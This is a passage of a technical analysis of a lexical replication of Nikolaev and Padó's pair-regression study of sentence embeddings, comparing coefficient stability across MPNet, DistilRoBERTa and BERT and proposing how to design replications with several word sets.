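| SameSubj | 0.12 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.17 → 0.05 |
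| SameVerb | 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.06 → 0.04 |
| SameAdv | 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.23 |
| SamePunct | 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| SameDet | 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Sum | | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

The sums are higher than the published R-squared values by at most about 0.02. They differ because no two sentences share everything, so the predictors aren't quite independent.

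In the sentence transformers, the subject explains around half of the variation with either word set. In BERT, the subject's share falls from 17% with the first set to 5% with the second, while the adverb's rises from 5% to 23%. A researcher who had started with the second set would have described BERT as sensitive to adverbs and nearly insensitive to subjects.

The shares also help explain why BERT's embeddings separated by punctuation mark and not by subject when Nikolaev and Padó plotted them in two dimensions, even though SameSubj had BERT's largest coefficient in the original results. Sharing a subject has a larger effect than sharing a punctuation mark but happens far less often, so the two explain about the same amount of variation.

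#### Separating the nouns from the unit

Part of the fall in BERT's subject coefficient comes from z-scoring. The replication changed the nouns, verbs and adverbs but apparently kept the same determiners and punctuation marks, so those two are a useful comparison. Their coefficients also fell, to 70% and 76% of the original values, probably because the new adverbs were farther apart, which increased the standard deviation by which every coefficient is divided.

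If the subject coefficient had shrunk only by those factors, it would have fallen from 1.27 to between 0.89 and 0.97. It fell to 0.65, so about half of the drop comes from the change of unit and the rest from the nouns. For the same reason, the change in the adverb effect is larger than it looks. The effect grew from about half the size of the punctuation effect to one and a half times its size. This calculation assumes that the effects of the words add together, which is only roughly true.

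The replication also tests whether BERT is a useful comparison. BERT's adverb coefficient doubled with the new pair, which suggests that the original adverbs were close together and might have understated the importance of adverbs. But the sentence transformers gave adverbs little weight with either pair, which supports the original conclusion. BERT was less informative about verbs, since its verb effect grew by only about a tenth relative to punctuation, while MPNet's verb coefficient grew by more than a third. How far apart BERT places a set of words is therefore weak evidence about how a sentence transformer treats them.

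### The transitive sentences and grammatical roles

Nikolaev and Padó list 12 nouns for the transitive sentences. With six verbs, two adverbs and a different noun for subject and object, these would give 1,584 sentences (12 × 11 × 6 × 2). The paper reports 672, which fits eight nouns (8 × 7 × 6 × 2). The plots of these sentences also show eight: "robot", "machine", "tree", "bush", "planet", "star", "wind" and "rain". The four missing nouns are the animals and people, so this collection has no sentences like "The dog chases the teacher."

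The replication list also has 12 nouns, but the sentences probably used only eight of them. For MPNet, the replication coefficients imply an R-squared of about 0.82 with eight nouns and 0.66 with 12, and the published value is 0.81. Both runs therefore probably used the same number of nouns, so their z-scored coefficients are comparable.

This regression has one variable for how the nouns overlap, instead of separate predictors for subject and object. Each coefficient measures the difference between one kind of overlap and no shared nouns.

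| Predictor | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same adverb | 0.49 → 0.54 | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.95 |
| Same verb | 0.73 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Same subject only | 1.44 → 1.48 | 1.45 → 1.54 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Same object only | 1.31 → 1.49 | 1.45 → 1.53 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| First subject is second object | 1.27 → 1.46 | 1.40 → 1.50 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| First object is second subject | 1.37 → 1.40 | 1.42 → 1.48 | 0.58 → 0.50 |
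| Both nouns, same roles | 2.98 → 3.19 | 3.08 → 3.23 | 1.60 → 1.56 |
| Both nouns, roles swapped | 2.85 → 3.07 | 2.98 → 3.14 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| R-squared | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.31 → 0.45 |

Here BERT was no less stable than MPNet: its coefficients changed by 0.09 on average, and MPNet's by 0.15. MPNet's coefficients are larger to begin with, and for both encoders the average change was about a tenth of the average coefficient. BERT's only large change was again in the adverb coefficient, which rose from 0.56 to 0.95. MPNet's verb coefficient fell by a third, after rising in the intransitive replication.

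The result about grammatical roles barely changed with new words. If roles mattered, "The robot chases the star" should be much more similar to "The robot sees the star" than to "The star sees the robot". With the original words, keeping the roles the same instead of swapping them raised similarity by only 0.13 in MPNet, 0.10 in DistilRoBERTa and 0.21 in BERT. With new words, the differences were 0.12, 0.09 and 0.22.

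That supports a claim about cosine similarity, but the embeddings may still contain information about roles. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subjects and objects drawn from the same 77 occupations. They approximated each embedding as a sum of terms, each combining a word with its role. These sums accounted for over 90% of the variation in the embeddings of three newer encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Simple classifiers could also identify the subject and the object from the embeddings with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the embeddings recorded only which two occupations were present. Zhang and McCoy didn't test MPNet, so its embeddings may not contain the same information, but their result does make "roles barely affect similarity" a safer summary than "roles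 are largely irrelevant".

### The long modifiers

Some noun phrases contain nouns that have little to do with the sentence's main event, like "photo" and "papers" in "The cat whose photo was in the papers". To test whether such phrases distract the encoders, Nikolaev and Padó attached one of four long modifiers to the subject. The replication used new modifiers, including "born under a bad sign" and "pictured on page seventeen".

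| Predictor | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same modifier | 1.01 → 1.18 | 1.02 → 1.26 | 1.62 → 1.83 |
| Same adverb | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.27 → 0.41 |
| Same verb | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Same subject only | 1.11 → 1.10 | 1.14 → 1.19 | 0.53 → 0.24 |
| Same object only | 0.97 → 0.99 | 1.27 → 1.09 | 0.42 → 0.17 |
| First subject is second object | 0.83 → 0.91 | 1.06 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.18 |
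| First object is second subject | 1.20 → 1.16 | 1.30 → 1.25 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
| Both nouns, same roles | 2.14 → 2.13 | 2.44 → 2.32 | 1.00 → 0.42 |
| Both nouns, roles swapped | 2.09 → 2.11 | 2.40 → 2.28 | 0.91 → 0.39 |
| R-squared | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

One of the original conclusions about sentence transformers didn't hold in the replication. Nikolaev and Padó wrote that, with one exception, a shared modifier mattered no more than a partial overlap in nouns. Their results contain two exceptions, both in MPNet, where the coefficient for a shared modifier is 1.01 and the coefficients for two of the partial noun overlaps are 0.83 and 0.97. In the replication, a shared modifier had a larger coefficient than any single shared noun in both sentence transformers, although some of the margins were only 0.01 or 0.02.

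Sharing both nouns still mattered more than sharing the modifier. Its coefficient was more than twice the modifier's in the original study and about 1.8 times the modifier's in the replication. The two nouns together also still explained more of the variation. In MPNet, they accounted for about 40% with both word sets, while the modifier's share rose from 19% to 26% with the new words. So the general claim that nouns outweigh long modifiers holds for the two nouns together, but not reliably for one noun.

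For BERT, the conclusion held even though the coefficients changed. In the original study, the modifier outweighed a shared verb and two shared nouns combined, by 1.62 to 1.40. In the replication, the margin grew to 1.83 against 0.86. But the noun coefficients fell by more than half, and the share of the variation that the nouns explained dropped from about 8% to 1%.

Results on the original sentences also give evidence that individual words matter. In MPNet, the coefficient is 0.83 when the subject of the first sentence is the object of the second, and 1.20 when the object of the first is the subject of the second. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on which sentence comes first, so these are the same relation, and the gap of 0.37 must come from which words were in each category. This gap is larger than any change in MPNet's coefficients between the two word sets.

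### The sentences with three actions

Nikolaev and Padó analysed sentences like "The man chases the cat, meets the hippo, and draws the rat" with two regressions. In the first, they checked whether two sentences had the same word in the same position. In the second, they counted how many verbs and nouns the two sentences shared, regardless of position.

| Predictor | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
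|---|---|---|---|
| Same first verb | 0.41 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
| Same second verb | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| Same third verb | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Same first noun | 0.33 → 0.49 | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.23 → 0.14 |
| Same second noun | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Same third noun | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.41 → 0.17 |
| R-squared, by position | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
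| Each shared verb | 0.78 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.64 → 0.85 |
| Each shared noun | 0.93 → 1.05 | 1.09 → 1.20 | 0.88 → 0.47 |
| R-squared, by count | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.52 → 0.41 |

The original study found that all three encoders gave more weight to shared nouns than to shared verbs. With the new words, this finding reversed for BERT. The weight of each shared noun fell from 0.88 to 0.47, while that of each shared verb rose from 0.64 to 0.85. The nouns' share of the variation fell from about 35% to 10%, and the verbs' share rose from 18% to 33%. In the other two encoders, both sentence transformers, the nouns' advantage grew.

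The results by position were similar. MPNet gave the middle verb and noun the least weight with both word sets. BERT, however, gave the last noun extra weight in the original study but slightly less weight than the middle noun in the replication. These position effects explain only about a tenth of the variation in any encoder.

### The two types without separate figures

In the January 2023 preprint, the replication tables for the gerund and ditransitive sentences are identical to the original tables. New words would be very unlikely to produce the same coefficients in three encoders, so the original tables were probably copied in by mistake. Nikolaev and Padó do report "comparable results" for the gerund replication in the text. They published their software with the paper, so other researchers can rerun both replications.

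The gerund sentences were meant to separate the effect of being a noun from the effect of being the subject. In "Abandoning the plan was a big mistake", the subject is built around a verb, and the nouns are the gerund's object ("plan") and the noun in the predicate ("mistake"). In MPNet, sharing the object noun had a coefficient of 1.01, sharing the predicate noun 0.99, and sharing the gerund 0.82. The nouns still have higher coefficients than the gerund, but the difference is smaller than the change in MPNet's verb coefficient in three of the four other replications. This result therefore needs replicating more than the large subject effect in the intransitive sentences did.

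The ditransitive sentences were a further test of grammatical roles. Once the regression accounted for how many nouns two sentences shared, having them in the same positions added almost nothing in MPNet, raising R-squared from 0.744 to 0.745. Contrary to the general pattern, a shared adverb had a coefficient of 1.05, higher than each additional shared noun (0.90) or a shared verb (0.93). In the other sentence types, MPNet's adverb coefficient was at most 0.54. The nouns here were all animals, while the adverbs were "happily", "quickly" and "secretly", so the nouns may have been more similar to one another than the adverbs were. The change of template could also be responsible, and separating the two explanations would require testing new words in the same template.

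### Was stability high?

Nikolaev and Padó report "high stability of coefficients across replications, higher for STs than for vanilla BERT" (STs are sentence transformers). The table below gives the average change in the coefficients, with the correlation between the two runs in brackets. The last row has no correlation because it has only two coefficients, too few for a meaningful correlation.

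| Regression | Coefficients | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 5 | 0.10 (0.99) | 0.14 (0.98) | 0.31 (0.19) |
| Transitive | 8 | 0.15 (0.99) | 0.09 (1.00) | 0.09 (0.92) |
| Long modifier | 9 | 0.08 (0.98) | 0.11 (0.98) | 0.28 (0.84) |
| Three actions, by position | 6 | 0.06 (0.88) | 0.06 (0.90) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| Three actions, by count | 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

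The statement is broadly fair for the sentence transformers. BERT was clearly less stable in three of the four sentence types that have separate figures. In the transitive sentences, BERT had a lower correlation than MPNet but a smaller average change, so which model was more stable depends on the measure.

A high correlation can also hide an important change. In the long-modifier sentences, both sentence transformers have a correlation of 0.98, yet the modifier's coefficient became larger than those for the single nouns. The correlation stays high because the coefficients for two shared nouns are much larger than the rest and barely changed.

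The four replications are not fully independent, because they reuse words. "Suddenly" and "predictably" replaced "quickly" and "slowly" in all three sentence types that contain an adverb, and BERT's adverb coefficient rose each time. These three increases are closer to one observation about two pairs of adverbs than to three separate findings.

MPNet's verb coefficient fell in the transitive, long-modifier and three-action replications, which all used the same six new verbs, such as "hears" and "pursues". It rose only in the intransitive sentences, which had different verbs. MPNet's coefficient therefore seems to depend on the choice of verbs, whereas DistilRoBERTa's hardly changed in the transitive and long-modifier sentences. Two word sets are too few to estimate how much either encoder's coefficient would vary with other verbs.

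Studies with other methods also suggest that verbs contribute more to sentence embeddings than the original results on intransitive sentences imply. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) modified and retrained sentence transformers to calculate how much each pair of words contributed to the similarity of two sentences. They used examples from a standard similarity test instead of templates, and found in a pilot study that the encoders focused on both nouns and verbs. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) found that nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to sentence embeddings. Both results are compatible with nouns ranking above verbs, but they fit the replication's verb coefficient of 1.02 in MPNet better than the original 0.74.

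## Are findings more stable for some models than for others?

In three of the four sentence types for which Nikolaev and Padó give separate replication figures, new words changed BERT's coefficients more than those of the two sentence transformers. Fine-tuning may have made the sentence transformers less sensitive to particular words, but the gap could also come from how it was measured or from other differences between the encoders.

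### Is the gap an effect of the measure?

One large coefficient can keep the correlation between two studies high even when the smaller coefficients differ. In the intransitive sentences, MPNet's SameSubj coefficient is two to three times the next largest, so the correlation between the original study and the replication would stay fairly high even if the other four coefficients had swapped values in the replication. Recomputing the correlation without the largest coefficients shows whether they are keeping it high.

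| Correlation between original and replication | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive, all five coefficients | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Intransitive, without SameSubj | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Long modifier, all nine coefficients | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Long modifier, without the modifier and the two coefficients for sharing both nouns | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.41 |

Dropping SameSubj changes almost nothing. In the long-modifier sentences, the large coefficients made BERT's results look more stable than they were. Its modifier coefficient is so far above the rest that it alone keeps the correlation high. Among the six smaller coefficients, the verb rose from fourth place to first, and the adverb from last to second.

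The result is different when change is measured proportionally. In the intransitive sentences, the average change was 14% of the average original coefficient for MPNet, 19% for DistilRoBERTa and 44% for BERT. Most of the gap between BERT and the other two models comes from SameSubj, whose coefficient changed by 5% in MPNet and 10% in DistilRoBERTa but fell by 49% in BERT. Without SameSubj, the average changes are 29%, 38% and 41%.

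So the gap is real, though each comparison rests on only four to nine coefficients. The order of the coefficients held up better in the sentence transformers, whichever coefficients are included. Their sizes were much steadier only for the subject, which is the main result to explain.

### How contrastive fine-tuning works

MPNet's developers fine-tuned it with a contrastive objective, which rewards an encoder for telling matching texts from mismatched ones. From Hugging Face's description, one training step goes as follows:

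1. Draw a batch of 1,024 pairs of matching texts, such as a question and its answer.
2. Compute an embedding for every text.
3. Compute the cosine between each first text and all 1,024 second texts.
4. Calculate a loss that is small when each text's true partner has a clearly higher cosine than the other 1,023.
5. Adjust the encoder slightly to reduce the loss.

The developers repeated this for 100,000 batches of 1,024 pairs. Training therefore used about 102 million pairs, less than a tenth of the 1.17 billion in their collection.

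Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed (2022), in *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning*, give the loss for text $i$ as

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(e_i,\,e_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(e_i,\,e_j^{+})/\tau}}$$

where $e_i$ is the text's embedding, $e_i^{+}$ is its partner's, $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner. A low temperature exaggerates differences between cosines.

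Suppose a batch has three pairs, the temperature is 0.05, and a text has a cosine of 0.5 with its partner and 0.4 and 0.1 with the two other texts it is compared with. The exponentials are $e^{10}$, $e^{8}$ and $e^{2}$, or about 22,026, 2,981 and 7. The partner's exponential is 0.88 of their sum, so the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the cosine of 0.4 to 0, its exponential drops to 1 and the loss drops to 0.0004. Pushing those two texts further apart would then reduce the loss by almost nothing.

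### Why fine-tuning might make noun effects steady

The loss falls only if the encoder detects something that distinguishes a text's partner from the other texts in the batch. The word "giraffe" helps a lot with this, unlike "the", which occurs in most of the texts.

*Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea as information gain, which measures how much the mix of words in sentences containing a given word differs from the mix in sentences generally. Information gain is close to zero for "the" and high for a word tied to one topic.

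They then measured how much each word contributes to a sentence embedding. Their main method, integrated gradients, moves from a blank sentence to the real one in small steps and adds up each word's effect along the way. Information gain explained 0.6% of the variation in these contributions in the base model that MPNet's developers started from, and 21.6% after fine-tuning. On two other collections of sentences, it explained less than 1% before fine-tuning, and 23% and 24% after.

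That is good evidence that fine-tuning shifts weight to informative words, although nearly four fifths of the variation remains unexplained. It is weaker evidence about nouns and verbs, because Kurita and colleagues didn't test parts of speech.

They also derived a theoretical result for a simplified encoder that averages word vectors and ignores context. When training reaches the optimum of an approximate version of the objective, half the squared length of a word's vector is roughly its information gain:

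$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \approx \text{KL}(w)$$

This, combined with the earlier formula for the coefficients of a pair regression, suggests why the coefficients might be steady. A slot's coefficient is proportional to half the average squared distance between its fillers. If the fillers' vectors are at right angles, that quantity equals their average squared length, and so is proportional to their average information gain. Replacing "cat" and "planet" with "wolf" and "building" would then barely change the coefficient, provided the new nouns were about as informative as the old ones. How close in meaning the nouns were to each other would have little effect.

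The assumption of right angles is plausible for unrelated words, because separating them further no longer lowers the loss once their cosine is near 0. Xiao and colleagues found that the average cosine between random tokens in the fine-tuned MPNet was close to 0. However, the assumption may not hold for "cat" and "dog", which are related. The derivation behind the formula also uses the dot product, while MPNet's training uses the cosine.

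This account would also fit the rise in the sentence transformers' verb coefficients in the intransitive replication. The original verbs, such as "appears" and "moves", look more general than replacements such as "stabilizes" and "bursts", so they may carry less information. Calculating the information gain of both sets of verbs from a large corpus would be an easy way to test this.

Nikolaev and Padó offer a different but compatible explanation, that the weight on nouns comes from the training data. Questions and conversations tend to return to the same people and things, while their actions change more often, so matching texts would share nouns more often than verbs. Reddit comments make up 62% of the pairs in MPNet's collection, which fits this explanation, but the developers sampled the sources with separate weights, so the share used in training may differ.

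This is a conjecture, which Nikolaev and Padó introduce with "We believe". They acknowledge that the datasets are too large for anyone to reason convincingly about their contents. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model on pairs in which only the verb identifies the right partner, and see whether the verb coefficient becomes larger than the subject's.

### Does token averaging let the peculiarities through?

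Averaging gives each token equal weight in the sentence embedding. In a seven-token sentence, changing the adverb directly replaces one seventh of the average, and anything odd about how BERT represents the new adverb enters the embedding with that weight. If a tokenizer splits a rare adverb into two tokens, the adverb gets twice the weight of a one-token word.

But MPNet averages its token embeddings too, so averaging alone can't explain why BERT was less stable. The difference must come from the embeddings themselves.

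Xiao and colleagues compared token embeddings in MPNet before and after fine-tuning, with the same averaging, on 1,359 sentences. After fine-tuning, the tokens of a sentence had nearly the same embedding. Their average cosine with the sentence embedding was 0.83, even after subtracting the typical cosine between random tokens. The embeddings of words like "has" and "is" varied more from sentence to sentence than before fine-tuning, while those of words like "onion" and "piano" varied less. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the embeddings of grammatical words come to follow those of meaningful words. If so, averaging does little harm in a sentence transformer, because the embeddings it combines are already similar and shaped by the important words.

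Averaging BERT's token embeddings gives every word the same weight, but it doesn't guarantee that every word has the same influence on the result. Nikolaev and Padó assume that averaged embeddings treat all words equally. However, Kurita and colleagues found that information gain explained 24% of the variation in word contributions in a smaller BERT with token averaging, before any fine-tuning. It explained only 0.5% when contributions were measured a second way, so it's unclear how far the assumption is wrong.

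A few numbers in the embedding may also dominate the cosine. In MPNet before fine-tuning, one of the 768 numbers supplied about 55% of the similarity between uses of the same word in different sentences. After fine-tuning, the largest contribution from any one number was 0.5%. If such a dominant number varied erratically with certain words, it could disturb every coefficient. But as Xiao and colleagues point out, a number that is large in every embedding raises all the cosines without changing which pairs are most alike, and z-scoring removes a uniform rise. In MiniLM, the top number supplied only 8% before fine-tuning, so any such problem depends heavily on the base model.

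### What the comparison can't separate

The three encoders differ in size and pre-training objective as well as in base model. BERT and MPNet nominally use the same pooling, but only MPNet's training optimised the averages themselves.

The two sentence transformers also aren't independent tests of fine-tuning. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the developers trained every model whose name begins with "all-" on the same collection of text pairs. The study includes no fine-tuned BERT and no plain MPNet, so it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the pretrained model it started from.

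Of the ways models differ, size is perhaps the least worrying for stability. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) found large differences between model families but little effect of size. However, they were looking for parts of the embedding space whose distances suit a given task, which is a different question from whether findings are stable across words.

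A cleaner test would compare one base model before and after fine-tuning, averaging the tokens the same way and fitting the same pair regression to many word sets, perhaps fifty. If the coefficients varied much less across word sets after fine-tuning, that would support the training explanation. If plain MPNet were already as stable as its fine-tuned version, BERT's instability would have more to do with BERT itself than with its lack of fine-tuning. Repeating the test on BERT and a fine-tuned BERT would show whether the result holds for a second base model.

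Kurita et al. and Xiao et al. come close to testing whether findings are more stable for some models than for others. Both compared base models before and after fine-tuning, including plain MPNet and the sentence transformer made from it, but they used natural sentences instead of a template with changing fillers.

Xiao and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning affects different base models similarly. For the 400 most frequent tokens, they measured how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between uses of the same token in different sentences. The changes in MPNet and MiniLM correlated at over 0.8. So fine-tuning seems to largely determine which words become more or less dependent on context, whichever of the two base models is used.

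The results of Kurita and colleagues bear more directly on stability because their regression was repeated on four collections of text. For BERT with token averaging, the slope relating a word's contribution to its information gain ranged from 0.079 to 0.100. For the sentence transformer that Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned from BERT, it ranged from 0.161 to 0.196. The highest slope was 27% above the lowest for BERT and 22% above the lowest for the sentence transformer, so fine-tuning roughly doubled the slope but barely changed its relative stability. The slope isn't a pair-regression coefficient, and each collection supplies far more words than a template does. Still, these results suggest that BERT without fine-tuning can give stable results when a regression covers enough vocabulary.

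### Two readings of BERT's movement

On a pessimistic reading, regression-based findings about BERT are unreliable. If BERT's adverb coefficient can go from fourth place to first, a statement such as "BERT weights subjects more than adverbs" has little value.

On the other reading, BERT's coefficients changed because the adverb pairs differ in meaning. "Quickly" and "slowly" are opposites on the scale of speed and fit into the same sentences, while "suddenly" and "predictably" describe different things. It is reasonable for an encoder to represent the second pair as further apart, and a larger adverb coefficient correctly reflects this. The sentence transformers would then look stable because they give little weight to adverbs of any kind.

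The figures give the second reading some support. The ratio of the adverb coefficient to the punctuation coefficient rose in all three encoders, as it would if the new adverbs were further apart. It nearly tripled in BERT and grew by 54% in MPNet and 13% in DistilRoBERTa. But the test replaced only one pair of adverbs with another, and the sentence transformers' punctuation coefficients are small enough for rounding and noise to affect their ratios.

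If BERT's representations reliably reflect how much adverbs differ in meaning, averaging over many adverb pairs would give a well-defined adverb coefficient, though BERT would need more words than MPNet to reach the same precision. If they vary erratically, for example because of how the tokenizer splits certain words, the average would mix effects of meaning with artefacts, and adding word sets would make it more precise without separating the two. Comparing BERT's distances between adverbs with human ratings of how different the adverbs are would help to show which explanation is right.

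Either way, the original ranking of BERT's coefficients doesn't hold for adverbs and subjects in general. A stable coefficient doesn't necessarily make an encoder better, since the adverb coefficient would always be zero for an encoder that ignored adverbs.

### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover many more models, although their questions differ slightly. In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 encoders, nine of them large language models, treat sentences a little like sets of information. For example, if two sentences share some content, a third sentence stating only that content should be at least as similar to each of them as they are to each other. Bansal and colleagues built about 192,000 test items from news sentences, using GPT-3.5 to merge neighbouring sentences into one.

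MPNet met both halves of this overlap condition in 28.7% of cases, compared with 24.0% for plain RoBERTa and 23.9% to 25.2% for the large language models. The gap was much wider in a test of differences, which uses a sentence stating what A contains and B doesn't. That sentence should be closer to A than to B, and it should be farther from B than A is. MPNet met both conditions in 33.0% of cases, compared with 12.3% for RoBERTa and 14% to 20% for the large language models.

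This agrees with the higher R-squared that Nikolaev and Padó found for sentence transformers, whose similarities depend more regularly on shared content. But the test may favour them. Bansal and colleagues averaged their percentages over several minimum margins, and an encoder whose cosines lie close together will fall short of a fixed margin more often, even if it ranks the sentences correctly. For the difference test, they also used sentence encoders to discard neighbouring sentences with a cosine of 0.25 or more. If those encoders included the sentence transformers, the filter selected the items on which they do well. The sentence transformers' advantage was under five percentage points on the overlap test, which didn't have that filter.

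R-squared is also an imperfect guide to stability. BERT's R-squared was lower for the transitive sentences than for the intransitive or long-modifier ones, but its coefficients were more stable for the transitive sentences. One would expect the opposite, because a low R-squared leaves more variation for particular words to explain.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) examines which sentences different models represent alike, using language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Two models can arrange sentences identically but along different axes, so their embeddings aren't directly comparable. The method rotates each model's embeddings to match the average across models as closely as possible, recalculates the average, and repeats until the average converges. It then scores each new sentence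 by how similar its rotated embeddings are across models.

Models agreed most on ordinary descriptions of everyday scenes and least on technical statements, fragments and stray web text. The sentence's probability was the best single predictor of agreement, with a correlation of 0.19 after accounting for other properties. The correlation was 0.14 for how easily people could picture the content and only 0.04 for word frequency.

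The correlations are small, but they matter for choosing fillers. Nikolaev and Padó matched their nouns for frequency, but frequency had almost no independent connection with agreement between models. Their transitive template also produces improbable sentences such as "The tree quickly pokes the wind". If a new word set makes the sentences more or less probable, encoders may diverge for that reason, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in how stable their findings are. Saha and colleagues measured agreement between models on a fixed set of sentences, so their results can't show which model's findings would hold with new words.

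### Stability across training runs is a separate question

A lexical replication tests the same encoder on sentences with different words. Another way to test a finding's stability is to retrain the encoder from a different random starting point and keep the words the same. Nikolaev and Padó tested one trained copy of each encoder, so their results don't show whether their findings would hold after retraining.

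Stability may depend on the kind of word as well as the model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each position in a text, they measured how much the runs' predictions of the next token differed. The runs agreed well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words their predictions differed more after training than before it. Late in training, the predictions became more similar across runs of the larger models, but hardly did so for the smallest.

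Two training runs could predict different words yet give the same coefficients, because predictions aren't embeddings. But researchers fill template slots with nouns and verbs, so a subject effect that is stable over ten word sets in one copy of an encoder might have a different size in another copy. Fehlauer and colleagues also used MultiBERT, a public collection of BERT models that differ only in their random starting point. Fitting one pair regression to several of these models with several word sets would show how much of the variation in a coefficient comes from the words and how much from the training run.

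Sentence length can also change the coefficients, even when the encoder and the fillers stay the same. With token averaging, a noun has a weight of one seventh in a seven-token sentence and one fourteenth in a fourteen-token sentence.

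## How should a replication with new words be designed and scored?

Nikolaev and Padó compared one set of words with one replacement, which can't show how far a coefficient usually moves. A better design uses ten or more sets. It costs little extra computing time and goes as follows:

1. Fix the encoder, the pooling method, the template, the predictors and the number of fillers per slot.
2. Define the population of words that the claim is about.
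3. Draw several word sets from that population at random, with no word in more than one set.
4. Match the sets on word frequency and number of tokens, or at least record both, and record how far apart the fillers are.
5. Write down which results would count as failure.
6. Fit the regression to each set separately, on both raw and z-scored cosines.
7. Report the coefficients from every set, including the ones that disagree.

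### What has to stay the same

Some of the details in the first step are easy to overlook. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a score for how well a model's activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones. A file with a different line-ending convention changed how the text split into tokens, which alone reversed the sign of a headline result. In a pair regression, the choices to write down include the layer that supplies the embeddings, whether the average includes special tokens, and the similarity measure. Gao and colleagues compared two kinds of predictor on word-recognition data for 4,026 words. All their methods ranked the same predictor higher on the full data, but the stability of that ranking in small samples depended on the distance measure and the preprocessing.

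The number of fillers per slot is less obvious. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that psychologists replicate with a new but comparable sample of stimuli, often a larger one to increase statistical power. A pair regression also needs more words, but bigger sets would change how often two sentences share a word, which would change the z-scored coefficients. The extra words should therefore go into additional sets of the original size.

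### Choosing the words

A claim about grammatical subjects needs a defined population of nouns. Nikolaev and Padó wanted nouns of middle to high frequency that refer to simple, concrete objects. A replication could turn these criteria into a list for a computer to sample from by setting a frequency range and using a dictionary or database that marks concrete nouns. The result would apply to the nouns on that list, but not to abstract nouns like "justice" or names like "Mozart".

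The statistics don't require strict random sampling. Frossard and Renaud point out that stimuli can be treated as a random effect as long as the researcher could have chosen others. But hand-picked sets tend to resemble each other. In the transitive sentences, Nikolaev and Padó's replacement list follows the original category by category. It replaces "cat" and "dog" with "pig" and "horse", "teacher" and "artist" with "soldier" and "farmer", and does the same for machines, plants, heavenly bodies and weather. This probably kept the spread of the nouns similar, so random draws might change the noun coefficients more than the small amounts observed. If a claim is about a mixture of categories, a researcher can draw at random within each one.

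Ten sets of the size used for the intransitive sentences need 80 nouns, 40 verbs and 20 adverbs. The sets shouldn't share words, because a shared word's peculiarities would make them look more alike than independently drawn sets. Researchers should set any rule for excluding words, such as verbs that don't fit all the nouns, before they compute the first embedding.

Word frequency needs attention because it may affect the cosine itself. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examines this problem for high-frequency words. But matching two words on frequency doesn't make them equivalent. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) put one noun at a time, such as "zombie", into fixed templates to measure how well a model handled its grammar, and found that the noun's frequency did not predict the model's performance.

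The number of tokens in a word matters because averaging over tokens gives a two-token word twice the weight of a one-token word. Tokenizers differ, so a word may be one token for BERT and two for DistilRoBERTa. Restricting the list to words that are one token for every encoder solves this, but it limits the population to common words.

The encoder's distances between fillers largely determine the slot's coefficient, so they should be reported but not used to choose the new words. If a researcher chose new verbs whose distances in MPNet matched those of the old ones, MPNet's verb coefficient would be the same almost by construction, and the replication would test nothing. Separately collected human ratings of word similarity are a safer basis for matching.

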